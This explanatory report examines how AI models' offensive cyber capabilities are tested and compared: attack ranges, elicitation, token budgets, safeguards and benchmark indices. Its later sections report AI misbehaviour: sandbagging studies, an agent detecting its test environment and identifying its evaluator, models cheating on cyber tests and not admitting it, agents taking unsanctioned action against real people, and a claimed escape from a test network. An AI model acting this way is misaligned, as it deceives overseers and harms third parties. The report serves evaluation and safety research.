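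In the April results, much of Mythos Preview's six-step lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it completed. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took in ten runs. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly above Opus 4.6's average of 16. This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6's average still includes its three best runs.

Ten runs is also a small sample. If a model finishes 3 out of 10, its true completion rate could be between about 7% and 65% (the 95% confidence interval). The difference between 2 and 3 completions for GPT-5.5 is therefore too small to be meaningful, and the similar result for Mythos Preview's first version doesn't establish that the two models were equally good. A model that never finishes in ten runs may still be able to. A model with a true completion rate of 20% would fail all ten runs about 11% of the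 time.

### Other ranges

CyScenarioBench counts only complete attacks. Its designers map each scenario as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions each step depends on. This lets them check how a model performs when one route closes and it has to find another. Epoch AI collected the scores several companies had published by June and confirmed with Irregular that they were comparable. The table adds Irregular's later results for the two OpenAI models.

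| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

Mythos Preview scored 12.6 points more than Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra scored 32 points more than OpenAI's previous model. Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 long scenarios, so its average of 59% mostly reflects failed attempts at attacks it can sometimes complete.

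OpenAI has its own suite of 15 ranges and reports the results in its system cards. The model gets an abstract goal and has to plan the attack, exploit weaknesses likely to be found in real networks, and link them together. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI records pass@16 for each range (whether the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts) and combines the results into a single pass rate, so each range counts for almost seven percentage points. A model with a 10% chance of success in each independent attempt on every range would pass about 12 of the 15 this way, but would score only 10% under CyScenarioBench's method. OpenAI's pass rates therefore show which attacks a model can manage at all, but little about how reliably it can do so.

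Booz Allen, an American consultancy that works for the government, tested 18 models on a live network. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), it divides an attack into seven stages, from scanning the target to controlling its whole network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished the attack, but that an inexpensive scaffold then closed the gap between the models. Booz Allen has since added newer models and revised its ranking.

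### What the first ranges left out

The early AISI ranges were easier targets than most real networks. AISI acknowledged in April that the ranges had no active defenders, meaning people or programs that watch for an intruder and respond. They also lacked common defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. A model could spend hours searching the network in an easily detected way and still get full marks, while staff at a real company might disconnect the compromised computer within minutes.

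The designers had also planted a route to the goal, so it always made sense to keep trying. A real attacker doesn't know whether a route exists and has to decide when to give up. The model also began with access to the network, so a completed run doesn't include the initial break-in.

All these differences make success more likely than in practice. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the think tank RAND, also called for active defenders.

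### Networks with defences

Newer ranges have filled some of these gaps. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges released in June, includes defences on individual machines. Models completed some realistic attacks and sometimes changed their attack code to get past the defences. But their results varied greatly from run to run, they missed less obvious ways in, and they struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in. They also left warning signals that defenders monitoring the network could notice.

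In December, AISI published results from three new ranges in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the defences in these ranges include up-to-date software, continuously running antivirus, and cryptographic signatures on network traffic. Mythos 5 finished one of the ranges, Doing Life, in 2 of 10 runs, and an open-weight model did about as well. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished an earlier range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 runs, so Doing Life is probably harder. It is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the defences, because the two networks differ in other ways too. To find out, testers would have to run the same network with the defences on and off.

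AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separately administered networks for corporate work, management and research. Endpoint protection software on each computer detects and blocks malicious activity. The model starts without an account on the company's network and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. The designers planted no route to that goal. Mythos 5 failed to finish Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) also covers the newer model's result in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

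| Model | Completed attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The range had no planted route, so Sol's failures alone might have meant that no route existed, but Astra's successes prove that one did.

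The gap between Sol and the two Astra models is too large to be due to chance, but 12 successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true completion rate as low as about 74%. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the results measure what the models can do, and a member of the public might not get the same help from them.

Several defences were still missing. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. No person or AI system responded to signs of an intrusion. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September. The network was small, with no real users, no accumulated old systems and none of the cloud services that most organisations use to manage logins.

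The lack of a response team matters more because the attacks were slow. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and removing the intruder. A 15.4-hour attack would escape them about 20% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack only about 1% of the time. Two models that complete every run on an unmonitored network could therefore have very different success rates on a monitored one. The real chance of detection depends on how the model spends its time, since an hour spent building a tool on its own machine produces no activity on the victim's network for defenders to notice.

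Irregular's tests give some reason to doubt that the newest models are much stealthier. When the tasks involved evading defences, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was far better at completing whole attacks.

The security company Alias Robotics reports in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that attacking models' success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, when an automated defender closed connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. The company is promoting its own approach to defence, so an independent test would carry more weight. The wide range of results suggests that a score against one defended network can't be generalised to others.

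The missing defences also matter for OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI says a model can reach it by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. AISI considers that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The findings are compatible if Zero Energy counts as hardened but not fully hardened, but the threshold doesn't specify how much hardening it requires. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy results support a claim about capability but not about uplift.

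### Faults in the test network

A range can contain weaknesses that its designers didn't intend. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router made the attack easier than AISI had planned, because the models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Real networks have such mistakes too, so the result is still informative, but it is weaker evidence that the models could have got in from outside. If Sol's runs had the same fault, it doesn't explain why Sol failed.

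Traces of earlier runs can also cause errors. RAND's researchers saw one AI model use progress that another model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. If testers don't restore the network to its original state after every run, they may credit one model with another's work.

In 2026, several developers disclosed that configuration errors had let models reach real systems during cyber tests. Booz Allen, however, describes the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an escape in which the model found new flaws itself. A test network must therefore stay isolated even when testers have made a mistake and a capable model is looking for a way out, while still resembling real networks closely enough to be informative.

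## How the test set-up changes the score

A test score depends on the model and on how hard the testers tried to get its best performance. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. It includes the tools they give the model, how long they let it work, how many attempts they allow and whether they train it further for the task. The elicitation gap is what the test missed:

elicitation gap = (best performance the model could reach) − (performance the test measured)

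Nobody can observe a model's ability directly, so the gap between its ability and its score is always an estimate. A genuine success shows that the model can do a task, but a model that failed might have succeeded under different conditions. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and the bound is looser when the testers made less effort.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which better elicitation changed results on some tasks far more than switching model versions did. If the same is true of cyber tests, greater testing effort could explain part of an apparent leap between two models.

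### Tokens

The simplest way to raise a score is to let the model work for longer. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's ranges by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no technical skill to get this gain. Performance rose log-linearly, which means that every doubling of the budget added about the same amount:

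average steps completed = a + b × log10(tokens)

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens. A 59% gain would take it to 15.6 steps with 100 million, which fits the average of 16 that the AI Security Institute reported in April. On that trend, a tenfold increase in tokens adds about 5.8 steps and a doubling adds about 1.7, so the number of tokens needed rises quickly with each further step. If the trend continued, which nobody has tested, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 70 billion tokens to average all 32 steps.

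A tenfold difference in token budget affected the score about as much as the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview led by six steps when both models had 100 million tokens. Comparing its result with the older 10-million-token figure for Opus 4.6 would have shown a lead of 12 steps.

A larger token budget used to make less difference to the score. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, explains that many earlier models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10 and none cost as much as $60, so a criminal could easily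 afford a larger budget than many evaluators had been testing.

A low budget doesn't affect all tasks equally. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the fewest tokens with which any model solved a task rose almost in proportion to the time a skilled human would need:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^β, with β between about 0.7 and 1.0

Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens a model needs by between 1.6 and 2. A task that would take a human an hour takes millions of tokens, and one that would take a week takes billions. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for judging danger. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

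AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolation, since AISI says the longest task in its set is 12 hours. AISI deliberately keeps the 2.5-million limit for some comparisons, even though it understates what the models can do. Without a limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

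Testers can find out whether they have stopped too early by plotting the score against the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures the slope at the end of the curve:

slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. That is a low threshold, because a model could meet it and still gain very little from another tenfold increase. On The Last Ones, the scores of three out of five models were still rising, while Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview at a high one.

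A model may be capable of more even when its score stops rising with extra tokens. The test software may have cut it off after a fixed number of actions, or summarised its notes badly. Extra tokens also help less in some fields than in others. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running the exploit it has written.

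Because the gains shrink relative to the cost, Irregular proposes another measure:

cost per success = (total cost of all attempts) / (number of successes)

Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts with a budget of $2 each, 20% at $10 and 25% at $40. The average cost per success is then $200, $50 and $160. Testers learn the most about what the model can do from the $40 budget, but an attacker who could retry without limit would choose the $10 budget.

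### Scaffolds, attempts and further training

Testers also have to choose the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and working loop. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that when two teams each test a model on their own best scaffold, nobody can separate the quality of the models from the quality of the scaffolds. It tries to isolate the scaffold's effect by running five models on the same tasks with three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistant work, so the size of any effect may not carry over to hacking. In Booz Allen's ranking of models on cyber tests, though, an inexpensive scaffold closed much of the gap between the models.

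Two studies from 2025 examined how much an attacker could add to a model. They came to very different results.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, started with an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They varied five things: the number of attempts, the length of each attempt, the instructions, how the scaffold worked, and further training on the model's own successes. They allowed no help from a stronger model or outside information. On puzzles from a competition for high school students, the model initially scored 58%. With less than $36 of computing (eight hours on one high-end graphics processor), they improved its performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline.

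Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before its release. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it, so testing only the released version would miss capabilities that an attacker could add. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below that of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be under its "High" threshold for cyber capability. Other methods, including better scaffolding, added no more than four percentage points.

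Spending $36 produced a large gain in one study, while a far larger effort produced almost none in the other. Much of the difference comes from the starting points. Wei and colleagues compared their improved system with a single attempt by the original one. In the setting where they found the largest gains, the attacker could start again after a failure, so the improved score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at its puzzles both before and after the training. gpt-oss had also already been trained extensively to work with tools, which left less for the extra training to add. Wallace and colleagues found that most of its remaining failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, rather than from gaps in its knowledge of hacking.

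The high school puzzles were also much easier, and the test set had only 36 of them. OpenAI's ranges were too hard to show whether training helped, because every model, including o3, scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints.

Wei and colleagues found that, for small budgets, most of the gain came from methods that need a target the attacker can reset, such as a private copy of a program. A live system may allow only one try, so the attacker has to prepare in advance. OpenAI's study also shows the limits of repetition, as its researchers estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

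The score also depends on whether the model learns if each attempt succeeded. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models could keep submitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test. Resubmitting raised the score by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points without it. All the cyber tests in that study gave such feedback, which is realistic for exploits because an attacker can usually tell when one has worked.

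Evaluators seldom explore these choices fully. Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier cyber evaluations, and none had varied more than two of the five factors. They recommend at least increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has stopped. How much further evaluators should go depends on which attackers the test is meant to represent. One company's safety framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, commits the company to basing its elicitation on the resources that the relevant attackers would have. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 75% on this point, partly because it didn't describe those resources.

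### Safeguards and substitute answers

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of defenders. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

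*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the handling of flagged requests caused problems for outside testers. Most of them used Anthropic's programming interface, which refused flagged requests unless the tester had turned on the option to retry them with Opus 4.8, an older model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded this only in a separate log entry. A tester who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

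Testers handled the substitute answers differently. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combined index, included them, and they made up about 8% of the total. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores with the substitutes and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's overall score, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

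Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in. This isn't a clean comparison of the models, because the classifiers decided which tasks went into each group, and one group may have been harder.

The choice matters most in cyber tests, where Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question. In Anthropic's own cyber tests, Fable 5 made no progress with substitution turned off, although nobody tried to get around the safeguards. The table shows how the choice would change the CyScenarioBench score, using the scores for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 given earlier. The first two rows are estimates that assume the classifiers flag every scenario from the start.

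| Treatment of safeguards | Score for the same underlying model |
|---|---|
| On, with refusals counted as failures | 0% |
| On, with Opus 4.8 answering | About 16.6% |
| Off (Mythos 5) | 36.7% |

All three figures would be valid, but they measure different things. The first two measure what an ordinary customer gets, depending on whether the substitute is available. The same issue arises in trials where the participants' assistant refuses to help. The third measures what an attacker could get by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model.

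Government testers mostly want to measure a model's underlying abilities. AISI says that, as a trusted partner, it can switch off developers' cyber classifiers to do this. Measuring those abilities separately is useful because Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time, so a score with them on may soon be out of date. Anthropic also considers it "likely impossible" to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of requests. AISI made progress towards one for Fable 5 in a short initial test.

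Testing at full strength can be dangerous. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports on tests in which AISI disabled the filters, allowed internet access and set up some prompts incorrectly. In some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. AISI had no purpose-built system to monitor the tests in real time. It later disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

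### The two versions of Mythos Preview

A model's name doesn't always identify the version that was tested. Developers save checkpoints during training, and an evaluator with early access may receive one that differs from the final release. Epoch AI found that this had confused the comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some of the published results came from an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, whose cyber skills were very close to GPT-5.5's. The version that Anthropic gave its partners on April 7 was much stronger. People who described the two models as roughly equal could therefore have been accurately describing the early checkpoint, not the version in use.

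AISI's range results show the same pattern. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the older one. That is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because if the two were equally good, a difference at least that large in the newer one's favour would occur by chance almost one time in five. The case is stronger because only the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, and because Epoch AI's comparison uses other tests. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change an estimate of what the best AI can do.

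Smaller mismatches are common. For instance, Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished checkpoint of gpt-oss and warned that their figures were not exactly comparable with those OpenAI published for the release version.

Outside testers also can't always get the latest model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. In December, AISI compared an open-weight model with Mythos 5, so a model that matched it in that comparison would not necessarily match Anthropic's best.

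### Deliberate failure and cheating

The problems so far arise when a model is trying to succeed. A model could instead underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Longer runs and better tools would not necessarily raise its score, because it could still fail on purpose.

To study how testers can uncover hidden abilities, researchers train models to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They then check whether a tester without the password can recover the ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in eleven such models, editing the model's internal activity during a run worked as well as further training. Further training had been the recommended method, but it changes the model permanently and requires examples with known answers. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which most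 outside testers don't have.

Testers in these experiments recovered some hidden abilities, but the same methods might not catch sandbagging that arose by itself, because a model might then hide an ability differently from one that researchers locked with a password. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models and another has to find the ones that underperform.

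A model would have to recognise a test to sandbag only when it matters. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside an isolated test environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Neither this experiment nor the password studies showed a released model deliberately failing a cyber test, so sandbagging remains a possible but undemonstrated source of error in published cyber scores.

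Cheating is a demonstrated one, and it pushes scores in the other direction. A score is a lower bound on ability only if the successes are genuine. AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cyber tests, meaning that it took actions outside the scope of the task. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

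| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Cheating could have raised GPT-5.4's score by at most 14.1 points and Mythos Preview's by at most 7.8, if every cheating run had counted as a success and would otherwise have failed. The comparison between them would then be off by about 6 points. The real error is probably smaller, because some attempts to cheat fail and in some runs the model would have solved the task anyway.

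Giving a model more tools can make cheating easier. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI testing, searched its old records and found models that had used the internet to look up solutions to capture-the-flag tasks. Cutting off the internet prevents this, but it removes a tool that a real attacker would have. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's researchers let the model browse but blocked sites with solutions, and they found no cheating through the browser.

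### Comparing two models fairly

Unequal effort can make a comparison misleading as well as imprecise. The invented scores below are for an older and a newer model on the same test, with only the token budget varying.

| Tokens per attempt | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 25% |
| 10 million | 30% | 45% |
| 100 million | 40% | 65% |

The newer model scores higher than the older one when both have the same token budget. But if its maker tests it with 100 million tokens and copies the older model's score from a report that used 1 million, the lead is 45 points, which is larger than at any equal budget. If a sceptic gives the older model 100 million tokens and the newer one 1 million, the older model appears to lead by 15 points. The older model's own score differs by 20 points between the lowest and highest budgets.

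Equal budgets don't settle everything, because the lead is 5 points in the first row and 25 in the last. AISI has found this pattern in real models, with newer ones generally gaining more from extra tokens. A fair comparison therefore needs several budgets, and the testers have to match these conditions at each one:

- **Budget:** the same tokens per attempt and the same time limit.
- **Attempts:** the same number, the same feedback after a wrong answer, and the same rule for scoring them (the average or the best).
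- **Tools:** the same scaffold, software, hints and internet access, and the same amount of extra training, if any.
- **Safeguards:** on for both models or off for both, with refusals and substitute answers counted the same way.
- **Version:** a named checkpoint for each model, with the date of the test.

Some of these conditions conflict. A scaffold designed around one company's models may hold back another's, so using the same scaffold for both can be unfair. Giving each model its best scaffold avoids that problem, but differences in the testers' skill then affect the result. It makes sense to publish both comparisons where possible.

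The same number of tokens can cost different amounts on different models. Anthropic priced Mythos 5 at less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, so the same money bought more than twice as many tokens. Comparing models at equal tokens is reasonable for a claim about capability, but equal spending is usually better for a claim about uplift, since attackers have budgets in dollars.

When testers can't put equal effort into every model, it helps to know which model got more. Wallace and colleagues could not retrain every model they compared with gpt-oss, and they expected most of the differences in set-up to favour their own model. Since gpt-oss still scored below o3, more effort on o3 could only have widened the gap. The ranking was therefore reliable, though the size of the gap was uncertain. If gpt-oss had scored higher, the test could not have shown whether the model itself or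 the extra training was responsible.

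## Combined scores and trends over time

Testing two models under equal conditions makes the comparison fair, but a benchmark still can't separate them if it is too easy or too hard for both. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds that, because models improve so quickly, they score in the middle of any test's range only briefly, so a single test can't show a long-run trend.

*A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose tasks are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences between models near that level, but not to differences between other models. Designers can cover a wider range of models by varying the difficulty, but this leaves few tasks at each level and makes scores noisier. Evaluators therefore combine several benchmarks into one scale.

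### Ability minus difficulty

The usual method comes from item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which each model has one ability and each task one difficulty:

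log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance that the model solves the task, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. If ability equals difficulty, the odds are even and p is 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the table of successes and failures.

CAISI converts the result into points, much like chess ratings. On the cyber scale in UK AISI and CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3, a model that gains 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task. How many percentage points this adds to its chance of success depends on where the model starts.

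| Weaker model's success rate | Odds | Odds for a model 400 points stronger | Stronger model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 190 to 1 | 99.5% |

On 100 equally difficult tasks, the gap between the models is about 41 tasks in the middle row and four or five in the last, although the difference in ability is the same. A few faulty tasks could hide the smaller gap.

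The method can also compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A solves 90% of an easy test and 50% of a hard one, so its odds of solving a task are nine times higher on the easy test. On CAISI's scale, the hard test is then about 380 points harder. Model B takes only the hard test and solves 75%, which puts it about 190 points above A. Model C takes only the easy test and solves 50%, which puts it about 380 points below A. B is therefore about 570 points stronger than C. This comparison relies on A's results, so if A's training suited the easy test, that test will look easier than it is, and C will look weaker than it is.

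A single score simplifies a model's cyber ability, because a model can be good at attacking websites and poor at attacking browsers. Kimi K3's cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of skill, so AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. That margin may still be too narrow, because the formula has no term for a model that is unusually good or bad at exploits in particular.

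The choice of benchmarks can change how a model ranks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but level with one released eight months earlier on CAISI's. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have chosen them to fit the results. CAISI's comparison weighted five subjects equally, so cyber skill made up only a fifth of the score.

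### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's general index of AI capability works with each benchmark's average score and adds a third quantity, the slope:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

A benchmark with a steep slope goes from nearly all failures to nearly all successes over a small range of ability, so it separates models well for a short time and then saturates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in the research paper behind the index, stress that the calculation uses no dates. Any steady rise in ability over time therefore doesn't come from the formula.

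In June 2026, Epoch AI applied a modified version of the method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025 and compared new models with it. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. A lead of this kind is a distance in points converted into time:

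months ahead = (model's score − score on the line at its release date) / (points the line gains per month)

The overlap between the two intervals doesn't by itself make the models indistinguishable, because both leads are measured from the same trend line and an error in that line shifts them together.

The index mainly measures exploit development. Only one of its benchmarks, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench consists of 405 smart contracts (programs that handle money on the Ethereum blockchain) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. ExploitGym and ExploitBench came out only after the model was announced, so an index calculated in April would have relied more on saturated tests and would probably have shown a smaller lead.

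The evidence behind the scores also varies in quality. For SCONE-Bench, Epoch AI took Mythos Preview's 100% from a remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. Under the scoring formula, a perfect score would require infinite ability, so this result can only set a minimum for the model's ability. Epoch AI also had to leave out some results that favoured the model, because AISI had published the newer checkpoint's three completed runs on Cooling Tower but not its average number of steps, and Anthropic's latest exploit tests had no known maximum score. Including these results might have increased the lead.

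To allow for impossible tasks, Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that its estimated ceilings (95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym) counted as 100%. This adjustment can change the result a lot when a score is near the ceiling. The next table converts the CyberGym scores of Mythos Preview (83.1%) and Opus 4.6 (74%) into points on CAISI's scale, treating all the tasks as equally difficult. The 85% ceiling in the table is hypothetical.

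| Assumed ceiling | Mythos Preview, rescaled | Opus 4.6, rescaled | Mythos Preview's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.1% | 74.0% | 95 points |
| 95% | 87.5% | 77.9% | 119 points |
| 85% | 97.8% | 87.1% | 325 points |

Scores far below a test's ceiling are much less sensitive to what that ceiling is assumed to be. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 55 points with no ceiling and by 61 with a ceiling of 65%. Epoch AI found that setting the ExploitGym ceiling anywhere from 50% up changed its results little. Hard new tests therefore provide better evidence of a leap in capability than old ones whose exact ceiling is uncertain.

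### Time horizons

Points on an index have no meaning outside that index. The time horizon, which METR introduced for software engineering, instead measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a chosen reliability, based on how long they take a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Models are usually much faster than people when they succeed, so the time horizon doesn't show how long the model works.

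To calculate a horizon, testers estimate how long each task takes an expert, run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(human time)

This is the item-response formula with human time as the measure of difficulty. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by b. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses the chosen reliability, usually 50% or 80%. With b = 0.6, an invented but plausible value, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Horizons at different reliabilities therefore can't be compared directly, although their growth rates can be if b stays about the same from model to model.

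If the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every d months, it increases by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. The table gives the published estimates. Peters' figures come from *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), and those of Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, come from Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*.

| Estimate | Reliability | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
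|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | Previous five years | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Up to late 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview to those results shortened it only to 4 months.

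Peters and Lyptus agree more closely on the doubling rate than on the horizons. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. Less than a year later, Lyptus measured horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. That is a difference of about five doublings, which would take roughly two years at Peters' rate, so most of it must come from the tests. Peters later acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that the earlier study gave each model a single attempt. Lyptus worked with ten professional security experts and gave the models two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

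Token budgets affect time horizons as strongly as they affect other scores. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave the model 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. Some of the gain may be luck, because Lyptus repeated only the failed tasks, so the retries could raise the score but not lower it.

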